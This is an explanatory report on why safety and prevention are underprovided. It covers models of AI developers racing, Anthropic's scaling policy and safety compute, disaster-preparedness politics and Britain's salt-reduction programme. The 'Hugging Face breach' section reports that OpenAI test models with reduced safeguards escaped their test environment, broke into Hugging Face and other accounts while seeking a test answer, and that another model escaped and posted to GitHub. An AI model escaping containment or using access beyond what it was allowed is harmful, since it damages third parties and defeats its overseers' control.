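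Under a common rule, every developer spends the same share of compute on capability research, chosen to maximise their combined value. One of them wins the prize however fast they go, so as a group they gain nothing by hurrying. They would cut capability research to 0.06% of compute, which would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 5.8%, or to 4.1% if the rule also reserved a quarter of compute for safety.

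Governments and investors would probably not tolerate a near halt lasting several years. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, the risk would fall only to 47%. Reserving a quarter of compute for safety without limiting speed would do less, leaving the risk at about 54%, because developers would race harder and put all the remaining compute into capability research.

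One developer's restraint reduces the risk about a quarter as much as the common rule does. If one of the three cut its research to 0.06%, its rivals would slow down from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. By Gan's formulas, the cautious developer would finish about 49 months after its rivals, and its chance of the prize would drop from a third to about 1%. The next table uses the same formulas to calculate each developer's expected value, with the value in a race set at 100.

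| What happens | Expected value to one developer |
|---|---|
| All three race | 100 |
| It slows down alone | About 80 |
| One rival slows down and it keeps racing | About 210 |
| All three follow the common rule | About 330 |

Every developer would be better off under the common rule than in the race. But each would do best by continuing to race while its rivals obeyed the rule, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it leaves this incentive in place.

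### How much of the danger comes from rivalry

How much of the race's extra risk is due to rivalry depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If developers first count all the hazard they add, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap.

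The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to every reason to hurry, including the prize. Either force alone produces a fairly slow race, with at most 3.1% of compute going to capability research, but together they raise that share to 50%. Gan therefore averages the results from the two orders, and repeats the calculation for a less dangerous world.

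| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | Contest's part of the gap, removed first | Removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

In the more dangerous case, rivalry explains more of the developer's neglect of safety than its small share of the loss does. This counts against a pure prevention-paradox account, in which each developer neglects safety only because the benefit goes to others. If the risk at full speed is 25%, however, the small share of the loss explains slightly more than half of the neglect.

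Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that developers put half their compute into capability research and calculated how strong the contest must be to make them do so, rather than measuring how strongly the market rewards speed. This method partly builds in a large role for the contest. When the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, leads developers to put that much compute into capability research. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk from AI in general were 5% to 10%, but a model of a rapid takeoff should probably assume a higher figure.

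The results also depend heavily on the number of rivals. Two developers would race much less, with a 53% risk of catastrophe, and four would race more, with an 81% risk.

Another limit, more important for low-salience risks, is that the model counts only damage to the three developers, which is why Gan's "small share" is one third. The common rule still produces great caution, since a catastrophe would destroy everything the developers own. But developers that cooperated perfectly to maximise their profits might do little about a slight rise in depression among chatbot users, because nearly all of that harm would fall outside the industry. Rivalry may therefore be the larger obstacle to preventing catastrophes, while diffuse harms may be neglected mainly because most of the benefit of preventing them would go to people outside the industry.

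### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models everyday errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes. In it, one company provides a language model to several firms that compete for customers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

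The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model. Each firm can pay for further training with its own data before it decides how much to sell. Accidents cost the firms money through damaged reputations or penalties. A firm with fewer accidents therefore has lower costs and can take business from its rivals.

This invented example uses Tsoy's sales formula. Two firms sell similar products, and each earns a profit of 100. One makes its chatbot safer, which cuts its costs by a tenth. Leaving aside the cost of the safety work and any change in fees, its profit rises to about 136 and its rival's falls to about 87. If the work costs 30, the firm will do it, even though the two firms' combined profit falls by 7. The rival then has good reason to do the same. Once both have paid for the work, each earns about 91, so they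 have invested more in safety than is good for their profits, while their customers get safer and cheaper products.

Tsoy finds that competition generally has this effect on the firms that use an AI model. The provider may still invest too little, because its safety work benefits all the firms and it recovers only part of that gain when bargaining over fees. In Tsoy's analysis, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, but a strict minimum cuts profits and could delay adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

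In the decision condition, *b* is positive for Gan's developers, who lose business by being careful, and negative for Tsoy's firms, who win it. The difference comes from who suffers the harm and whether anyone notices. A customer who misses a refund because of bad advice complains to the travel agency. Chatbot users who come to believe something false tend not to complain, and the ratings in the previous section suggest that many of them liked the answer. Tsoy's mechanism is therefore probably weakest for low-salience risks.

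### Whether rivals can hold back

In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and keep to it. Real developers can watch each other and change course, which may make restraint easier. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

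The firms race if the danger is low. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and a firm in the lead stops at some distance beyond the safety threshold and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and firms are more patient.

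In a simplified example, two equally advanced firms' profits would grow by 20% a year at full speed, and safety research moves half as fast as development can. Limiting development to the pace of safety research would reduce that growth by 10 percentage points. If racing ahead carried a constant annual risk of disaster, both firms would prefer mutual restraint only if that risk exceeded about 10%. Many people would consider a much smaller risk unacceptable, but these firms consider only their own lost profits.

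Salience therefore matters directly, because firms respond to the risk they perceive. If they underestimate a high risk, they may race when they would otherwise have held back. This is an inference, since the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the true risk. Fudenberg and Koh do examine a related problem, in which a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product. A longer delay before release lets the firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes cheating more attractive and restraint harder to sustain.

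*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a less optimistic account of crowded markets. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. As the number of firms grows, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

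Staying in the race can be rational even for a firm that expects to lose money, as an invented example shows. Suppose that AGI brings the winner $30 billion if all goes well, that a catastrophe costs every firm $50 billion, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60%. Even the winner should expect to lose $18 billion. But if one of five equal firms drops out and the danger stays the same, it still expects to lose $30 billion from a catastrophe that another firm causes. If it stays in, it has a one-in-five chance of winning the race, which reduces its expected loss to $27.6 billion.

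The university's account of the research (UChicago Harris, 2026) adds that a firm that convincingly commits to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what they keep anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. None of the models establishes how real developers would respond, but in all of them one company's restraint can change its rivals' behaviour.

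### Anthropic's position on slowing down

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules about the safeguards that its more capable models require. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review, the AI writer Mowshowitz describes the change as taking back a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. Anthropic said it made the change because of what would happen "if one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures while others moved forward". Mowshowitz calls this an excuse and objects that the company no longer has to keep itself physically able to pause.

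The reason restates the decision condition: a pause would lose Anthropic business and avoid less harm than it appeared to, because others would carry on. Gan's model supports part of this argument. One developer's restraint achieves far less than a common rule, and the developer pays for it. But it still cuts the probability of catastrophe by 18 percentage points in the model. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right that credible caution slows rivals, giving up a firm commitment also gives up that influence.

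Anthropic took a similar position in October, when it filed to sell shares to the public. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company indicated that it would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow development only if the whole industry did. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also warned investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and argues that developers must outpace competitors to profit from that spending.

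### What developers spend on safety

Anthropic published the best current figure on spending in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a proposal for making developers' progress more visible to the public. The figure covers one week at one company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, and research driven by AI itself used about 12%.

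Anthropic cautioned that safety research often needs less compute than training a leading model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. A team that studies a model's behaviour for months may use few chips but cost a lot in salaries. The share of compute spent on safety could therefore understate the company's total effort, and a single week's figure may not be typical.

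The 6% figure looks low against three benchmarks, though none measures quite the same thing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), a companion to the paper on racing, cites the first two. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to keeping superintelligent AI under control. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The third benchmark is Gan's own illustrative starting point, in which safety receives 5% of all compute, or about 9% of research compute.

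Underinvestment means that the benefit of spending more would exceed the cost. Falling short of a pledge or a recommendation does not prove this, because each reflects what somebody thought was right. Gan's companion paper makes a rough calculation possible. In it, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff period, deprives customers of about 2.1 months' worth of AI services. Dividing this loss by the fall in risk gives the size of catastrophe at which the extra safety work breaks even.

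| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | With the extra safety work | The work pays if a catastrophe is worse than losing |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51% | About 9 months of AI services |
| 25% | 14% | About 19 months |
| 5% | 2.6% | About 7 years |

A permanent loss of human control would be far worse than seven years without AI services. By this standard, a developer that stayed at 5% would be spending too little even if the risk was fairly small. This conclusion depends much more on whether safety research works than on the size of the risk. Gan assumes that extra compute produces useful knowledge that still applies to much stronger models. If the extra research removed only a tenth as much risk, the break-even losses would be ten times as large, and if it removed none, the spending would be wasted.

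Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value people place on staying alive. At the values Jones uses, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger lies within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how effective the spending is. Most of the cases Jones modelled justified spending at least 1%, even with no value placed on future generations.

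The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year, and 1% of that is $300 billion. That is more than twice the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised in total by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's figures. Jones's benchmark applies to society as a whole, and no single company could meet it. Even if a developer spent as much on safety as its owners would accept, society could still be spending far too little.

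More direct evidence comes from what developers say they would do if their rivals agreed. Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. If they meant it, the industry is moving faster than these leaders think wise, and so is underinvesting in caution by their own standard. However, executives can endorse a slowdown without acting on it, and critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

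The case is therefore fairly good for catastrophic risks, if safety research works, but much weaker for the diffuse harms in the previous section. No chief executive has to fear that chatbot flattery will destroy the company, and the 6% figure does not measure how much safety work addresses such problems. Developers may well be spending too little on them, because so much of the benefit would go to other people, but showing this requires an estimate of *L*, which nobody yet has for chatbots.

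## Disaster preparedness: prevention that leaves nothing to see

Researchers have estimated how much damage preparing for floods, storms and earthquakes prevents, but nobody can yet do the same for the harm a safer chatbot avoids. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, calculated that each dollar the US federal government spent on preparing for natural disasters prevented about $15 of later damage. Yet between 1985 and 2004, the government spent only $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief. Disasters did an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year to property and crops over that period.

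Many political scientists blame governments' neglect of disaster prevention on voters, who notice a relief cheque but never see the flood that a levee prevented. External benefit explains little of this neglect, because a national government has no commercial competitors and its flood defences mostly protect its own citizens.

### What voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra compared federal spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, in more than 3,000 counties. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, beach protection and planning for earthquakes. They estimated an equation of this form:

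vote share = *a* × damage + *b* × relief + *c* × preparedness + *d* × previous vote share + county effect + year effect

Vote share is the percentage of a county's vote that went to the president's party. Damage and both kinds of spending cover the three years before the election, and each is measured as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person. The county effect controls for fixed traits of a county, such as lying on the coast or usually voting Republican, and the year effect controls for national swings. The estimates therefore depend on whether the president's party did better than usual in a county after spending there was higher than usual.

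Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the incumbent party's vote share, and Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000. They found no detectable gain from preparedness spending. They then separated money paid to individuals from money spent on whole communities. The table uses their estimates to calculate the effect of raising each kind of spending from $1 to $10 a person.

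| Type of spending | Change in vote share (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Relief paid to individuals | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Relief for communities | −0.1 | −0.6 to 0.4 |
| Preparedness paid to individuals | −0.2 | −1.9 to 1.5 |
| Preparedness for communities | −0.2 | −0.5 to 0.1 |

Only relief paid to individuals clearly earned votes. Voters did not reward debris clearing after a hurricane, even though anyone can see it, which complicates the usual story that prevention goes unrewarded because it is invisible. They may have been responding to the money they received more than to disaster policy. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the estimate of its effect on votes is too imprecise to be useful.

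Healy and Malhotra tested other explanations. Projects that began and ended within one president's term earned no votes either, so the lack of credit doesn't seem to come from projects finishing under a successor. Larger projects and spending in the year before the election did no better. They had no data on news coverage, so they could not test whether voters were unaware of the work.

The $15 figure comes from a separate comparison of preparedness spending with later damage. A 1% increase in spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle, or about $49.4 million. That is $7.37 saved for each dollar spent. Flood defences last longer than four years, so Healy and Malhotra also counted savings in later cycles, allowing 4% a year for interest and 6% for wear, to get about $15.

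The estimate's standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27 per dollar spent, even if the assumptions about interest and wear are right. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably save less. But even at $3 the money would be well spent, so the evidence of underinvestment is much stronger for disaster preparedness than for AI.

The imbalance also grew. Relief spending rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53, excluding a new programme of grants to fire departments that was mostly a response to terrorism.

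### Why sensible voters might distrust prevention

Voters could behave this way without being short-sighted, though Healy and Malhotra call them myopic. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a formal model in which voters are fully rational but do not know politicians' motives. These voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any incumbent who spent more.

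A made-up example, much simpler than the model, shows how suspicion can lead to this. Suppose 20 of every 100 politicians are corrupt and would use a large flood-defence project to enrich their friends. The other 80 are honest and ask for a project only when their area needs one, which happens in one term out of ten. Voters can't judge the engineering, so they can't tell whether a project is needed. In a typical term, all 20 corrupt politicians and 8 honest ones ask for the money, so 71% of those who ask are corrupt. Voters therefore have good reason to vote out anyone who asks. Honest politicians who foresee this will stop asking, even when a town badly needs a levee, which makes a request even stronger evidence of corruption.

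Relief attracts less suspicion than prevention because a family whose house has flooded can see whether the cheque arrived. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes an experiment in which leaders could exaggerate to citizens who were contributing to prevent a disaster. Researchers varied whether the leaders gained personally when citizens contributed too much. Citizens trusted leaders less and contributed less when the leaders stood to gain. AI developers that ask for regulation face similar suspicion about their motives.

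Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters dislike prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Even most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government preferred prevention. Respondents also did not consider the risk of misspent money an especially good reason to favour relief, which counts against distrust as the main explanation.

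Gilens and colleagues then asked people to imagine a governor running for re-election. Each respondent rated four versions of the governor, who had either increased or declined to increase spending on either prevention or relief. The researchers told respondents that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising it on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

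Supporting prevention in a survey commits people to nothing, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster preparedness before voters at general elections. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. With only 11 measures, one more defeat would have put the approval rate for preparedness slightly below the overall rate, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster. This suggests that preparedness is about as popular as other measures legislatures put to a vote, which is still more popular than Healy and Malhotra's results would suggest.

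The two sets of findings are compatible, because everyone in the survey knew what the governor had done, while in a real election hardly anyone may know. Officials may also misjudge the public. Legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor. An official who believes this has little reason to advertise a new levee.

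If this is right, voters see neither the prevention work nor the flood it prevented, and publicizing the work could help. Healy and Malhotra found suggestive evidence of this in Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in participating counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain the gap.

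### How repairs crowd out prevention

Invisible success is one of several obstacles to prevention. In *The Paradox of Disease Prevention* (2013), the physician Harvey Fineberg also mentions that prevention lacks drama, that its rewards arrive late, and that people care less about statistical lives than about the lives of patients they can see. People come to accept avoidable harm as normal. They also expect prevention to save money, while they expect treatment only to be worth its cost. Flood defences that return $15 for every dollar spent do save money, but many worthwhile safety measures would not.

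In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) describe an obstacle that remains even when everyone agrees that prevention is worthwhile. They did more than a dozen case studies of companies, in industries including cars, semiconductors and chemicals, to find out why programmes to improve working practices so often fail.

A worker can spend an hour making things or improving the process, for instance by finding out why a machine keeps breaking. Improving the process means giving up an hour's output, and it may achieve nothing. If it works, it raises the output of later hours, but only after a delay that can be a few months for a simple machine and several years for something as complex as product development.

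A manager who is behind target therefore pushes staff to produce more. They work longer hours, and when they can't work any longer, they skip maintenance and training. Output rises at once, and because the machines do not deteriorate straight away, the shortcut seems to have worked. Later, breakdowns become more common, so the team falls further behind and has even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. A manager at an electronics plant told them that supervisors "had to spend all their time just trying to keep the line going".

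A single month of reduced prevention can start the cycle, as an invented example shows. A maintenance crew has 400 hours a month. It normally spends 300 on repairs and 100 on prevention, which keeps breakdowns steady. Each hour of prevention below 100 adds half an hour of repairs to every later month. In one busy month, the manager moves 40 hours from prevention to an urgent order, and never does so again.

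| Month | Hours of repairs | Hours left for prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent order | 300 | 60 |
| 1 | 320 | 80 |
| 2 | 330 | 70 |
| 3 | 345 | 55 |
| 4 | 368 | 32 |
| 5 | 400 | 0 |

Within five months the crew does nothing but repairs. The cycle can also run the other way, since an extra 40 hours of prevention at the start would have reduced repairs and freed more time each month. Repenning and Sterman saw this happen in a few companies whose leaders deliberately reinvested the saved time in further improvement. In most of the others, deadline pressure prevented it.

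They did not study AI developers, but the conditions for the trap seem to be present. If safety staff spend their time checking the next release and dealing with the last incident, they have less time to build tools that would catch later problems. The resulting harm is easy to miss because it comes later, and competition between developers adds deadline pressure. We would need internal records, such as how staff divide their time between urgent checks and longer projects, to establish whether any developer is actually in the trap.

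### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the solution to a test of hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Reducing safeguards can be a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it makes safety depend more on containment and monitoring.

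*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the intrusion to 9–13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. According to a Reuters report that Forlini cites, OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape only over the following weekend. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July. It later said that its models had broken into four accounts on four public services in total, but that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion.

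If OpenAI had stopped its models on 9 July, Hugging Face would have been spared, and outsiders might never have known that there was anything to stop. OpenAI would have paid for the monitoring, while much of the benefit would have gone to another company. Outsiders learn of near misses only if the developer chooses to disclose them. OpenAI did so the day before it acknowledged the breach, when it described a separate incident in which it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

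Forlini reports that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the more capable of the two models it had named, and barred its researchers from using it. One incident cannot establish that developers take precautions only after a visible failure. OpenAI might have tightened its controls anyway as its models improved, and nobody can observe what it would have done had there been no breach that summer. A proper test would compare developers that had a public incident with similar developers that did not, and follow both for years. Healy and Malhotra had more than 15,000 county election results to work with, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and any list of incidents omits the failures that nobody noticed.

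### Which AI risks the public notices

Most people gave AI a low priority in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Respondents were more concerned about unemployment, war, mental health and climate change than about AI.

People can be concerned about a low-salience issue. In several polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% said they were worried about losing control of AI. A person can sincerely give that answer and still never vote, write a letter or change products because of it. Gilens and colleagues' respondents may likewise have had a real preference about disasters that few politicians hear about.

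Some AI risks hold people's attention better than others. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Human extinction ranked last in every demographic group. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through several well-publicised warnings of extinction, then rose in late August 2025 when the press covered suicides linked to AI. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public in favour of regulation, so they have an interest in finding that the right message can mobilise people. That interest is less likely to explain the low ranking of extinction, because extinction is among the risks they most want governments to address.

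The suicide stories also show that salience depends on the form harm takes as well as its total size. Distress among chatbot users is a diffuse risk of the kind Rose studied, but the public noticed it when a particular teenager died. A slight rise in depression across millions of users would leave newspapers without an identifiable victim to write about.

All this evidence predates the Hugging Face breach, so it cannot show whether the breach changed people's priorities. To find out, pollsters would have to ask similar people the same ranking question again, and even then a rise might reflect job losses or new products in the same months. The breach also lacks most of the features that worked in the message tests, since its direct victim was a technology company.

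### Whether quiet safety work lowers later investment

If visible failures lead people to invest in safety, preventing them might reduce that investment. Some people who write for donors to AI safety argue that developers and governments spend according to how worried they are, and that they worry when something goes wrong in public. On this view, a donor who pays to prevent small public failures may only replace money that developers would soon have spent themselves. On a stronger version of the argument, the work could do harm, because a frightening but limited incident might have led to lasting regulation or a treaty before AI became capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

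The basic version proves less than it seems to, because in a simple model donors' money always does some good, though possibly not much. Suppose that every $10 million of safety work prevents one public incident, and that every incident leads developers to spend another $10 million on safety. If donors pay for $10 million of extra work, developers will cut their own spending by $5 million, so total safety work still rises by $5 million. If developers cut the full $10 million, incidents would return to their old level, and so would developers' spending. If each incident instead led developers to spend another $90 million, they would cut $9 million and the total would rise by only $1 million.

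The stronger version depends on incidents producing a lasting response, and the record of natural disasters is discouraging. In Healy and Malhotra's data, counties that suffered more damage received more relief but showed no clear increase in preparedness. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, did have an effect. Experts had already warned that much of California's Central Valley was at risk of severe flooding, and in 2006, with Katrina in mind, Californians voted for $4.1 billion of flood defences. In New Orleans, 30% of residents surveyed in late 2006 named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions were worded differently, but a drop that large probably reflects a real loss of interest.

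Katrina's main lasting results were flood defences and new laws, which do not depend on people staying worried. This suggests that an AI incident will matter most if someone has a workable rule ready while the public is paying attention. It also suggests that governments may guard against a repeat of the last failure rather than prepare for the next one. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, a developer might contain its tests more securely but do nothing about models that flatter users.

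There is also a moral objection to leaving a known danger in place so that people can learn from the accident. The people harmed would not have agreed to it, and nobody can promise that an accident will stay small. The argument for allowing such accidents depends on early failures being survivable when later ones may not be, but nobody knows when AI will pass from one stage to the other.

Much safety work does not hide warning signs. Better monitoring reveals more of them, and research on controlling much stronger models has little effect on how often today's models fail in public. People who argue that safety work can hide warning signs generally accept this and recommend such research, along with ways to verify treaties. A developer can also publish its near misses, which would warn others without anyone having been harmed.

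## Salt in British food: targets agreed for a whole industry

Governments pay for most flood defences, but competing companies bear the cost of reducing salt in processed food, and each of their customers gains very little. AI developers are in a similar position when they reduce small, widespread harms. Britain persuaded much of its food industry to use less salt without passing a law, so its experience is a useful test of voluntary agreements.

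Too much salt raises blood pressure, which leads to strokes and heart attacks. About three-quarters of the salt in the British diet is already in food when people buy it, so advice to add less at the table can have only a limited effect.

### How the programme worked

In 2003 the Food Standards Agency (FSA), a public body independent of ministers, set out to reduce average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 grams by 2010. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* describes its approach. In 2006, after consulting the industry, the FSA published salt targets for 85 types of food. It kept a databank of the salt in products on sale and ran national surveys that measured intake from 24-hour urine collections, rather than from what people said they ate. "Traffic light" labels and an advertising campaign encouraged shoppers to care about salt, and the share of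 adults who said they were trying to eat less of it rose from 34% to 43%.

The targets were voluntary, but companies had reason to think that ignoring them might lead ministers to legislate. *Food and the responsibility deal* (MacGregor, He and Pombo-Rodrigues, 2015) attributes the programme's success partly to this threat. The account is not neutral, because MacGregor also chaired a campaign group that had pressed for the programme.

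### Why a bakery would not act alone

Suppose a bakery makes £10 million a year from bread. New recipes with less salt would cost it £100,000. If its rivals changed nothing, 3% of its customers would switch to saltier bread, which would cost it another £300,000. The change would save £5 million by preventing illness, but almost none of that would go to the bakery.

In the decision condition used earlier for AI developers, *c* is £100,000, *b* is £300,000 and *s*, the bakery's share of the avoided loss, is close to zero. The bakery therefore has no reason to cut salt unless it expects that defying some outside pressure, such as bad publicity or the prospect of a law, would cost it more than *c* + *b*, or £400,000. If every bakery cuts salt together under an industry-wide target, *b* largely disappears and the pressure required falls to about £100,000. The threat of bad publicity or a law is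 enough to supply that much pressure, but it would not be enough without the target.

An AI developer is in much the same position when a harm is diffuse, as with flattery, but not when the harm is a catastrophe that would also ruin the developer.

Salt also has an unusual advantage in that people get used to eating less of it. Girgis and colleagues (2003), in *A one-quarter reduction in the salt content of bread can be made without detection*, cut the salt in one group's bread by about 5% a week until it was down by a quarter. That group was no more likely to report a change than people whose bread stayed the same. Companies that move slowly and together therefore lose few customers. Users might similarly get used to a chatbot that flatters them less, though nobody has tested this over months. They would be less likely to get used to one that was worse at their work.

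### What happened to salt, blood pressure and deaths

Between 2004 and 2011, salt fell by 57% in breakfast cereals and by 25% in sweet biscuits. Average intake fell by 15%, from 9.5 grams a day to 8.1 by 2011, according to *Systematic review of dietary salt reduction policies*. That was only 40% of the reduction the FSA had wanted.

*Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England* (Millett, Laverty and colleagues, 2012) found that salt intake fell at a similar rate across social groups between 2003 and 2007. Poorer people ate more salt both before and after, so the programme neither closed nor widened the gap. This supports McLaren and colleagues' argument that changing people's surroundings need not favour the better off.

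*Salt reduction in England from 2003 to 2011* (He, Pombo-Rodrigues and MacGregor, 2014) compared the fall in salt intake with trends in blood pressure and deaths. Over those eight years, deaths from stroke fell by 42% and deaths from ischaemic heart disease, which causes heart attacks, by 40%. Among people who were not taking drugs for blood pressure, average systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) fell by 2.7 mm Hg after adjustment for factors such as age, income, alcohol and weight. He and colleagues thought that eating less salt explained most of that fall in blood pressure. They attributed only part of the fall in deaths to salt, because smoking and cholesterol had also declined and treatment had improved.

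Other research allows a rough check. *Effect of longer term modest salt reduction on blood pressure* (He, Li and MacGregor, 2013) pooled randomised trials and found that eating 4.4 grams less salt a day lowered systolic pressure by about 4.2 mm Hg. Proportionally, eating 1.4 grams less would lower it by about 1.3 mm Hg, or half the fall that He and colleagues observed. *Age-specific relevance of usual blood pressure to vascular mortality* (Lewington and colleagues, 2002) found that middle-aged people whose systolic pressure is 20 mm Hg lower have roughly half the risk of dying from stroke or heart disease. On that basis, a fall of 1.3 mm Hg would reduce these deaths by about 4.5%.

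Salt probably accounts for only about a tenth of the fall in deaths. *Systematic review of dietary salt reduction policies* reports an estimate from He and colleagues that eating less salt might cut deaths by about 36%, but that figure is far too high to be due to salt alone.

In a country with 45 million adults and 100,000 such deaths a year, even a 4.5% reduction would mean 4,500 fewer deaths a year, or one for every 10,000 adults. This is a fairly clear example of Rose's paradox, because the benefit is large across the population but too small for any shopper to notice.

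The evidence that the programme caused the fall in salt intake is better than the evidence on deaths, since intake fell while the salt in many common foods was falling. But the programme reached every shopper in the country at once, so there was no comparison group. *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior* notes that researchers still do not fully understand how much of the decline came from new recipes and how much from people choosing different food.

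### Looser oversight after 2011

In 2010 a new government moved responsibility for salt from the FSA to the Department of Health. The following year it launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies chose which pledges to sign and reported their own progress. Salt targets remained, but the government preferred partnership with the industry to regulation, so companies that missed the targets were less likely to face regulation.

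*Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Laverty et al., 2019) compared the trend in salt intake before and after the change.

| | Yearly fall before 2011 | Yearly fall from 2011 | Extra daily salt after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.20 g a day | 0.11 g a day | 0.54 g |
| Women | 0.12 g a day | 0.07 g a day | 0.30 g |

The last column is six times the difference between the two trends. Laverty and colleagues put such differences into a computer model of the English population and estimated that the Deal led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2017.

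These estimates assume that salt would have kept falling at its old rate, but it might not have, because companies tend to make the easiest cuts first. The slowdown fits the view that weaker oversight matters, but it could also be typical of any salt programme in its second decade. A country that had made the same early cuts and kept its oversight would be a better comparison than Britain's own past.

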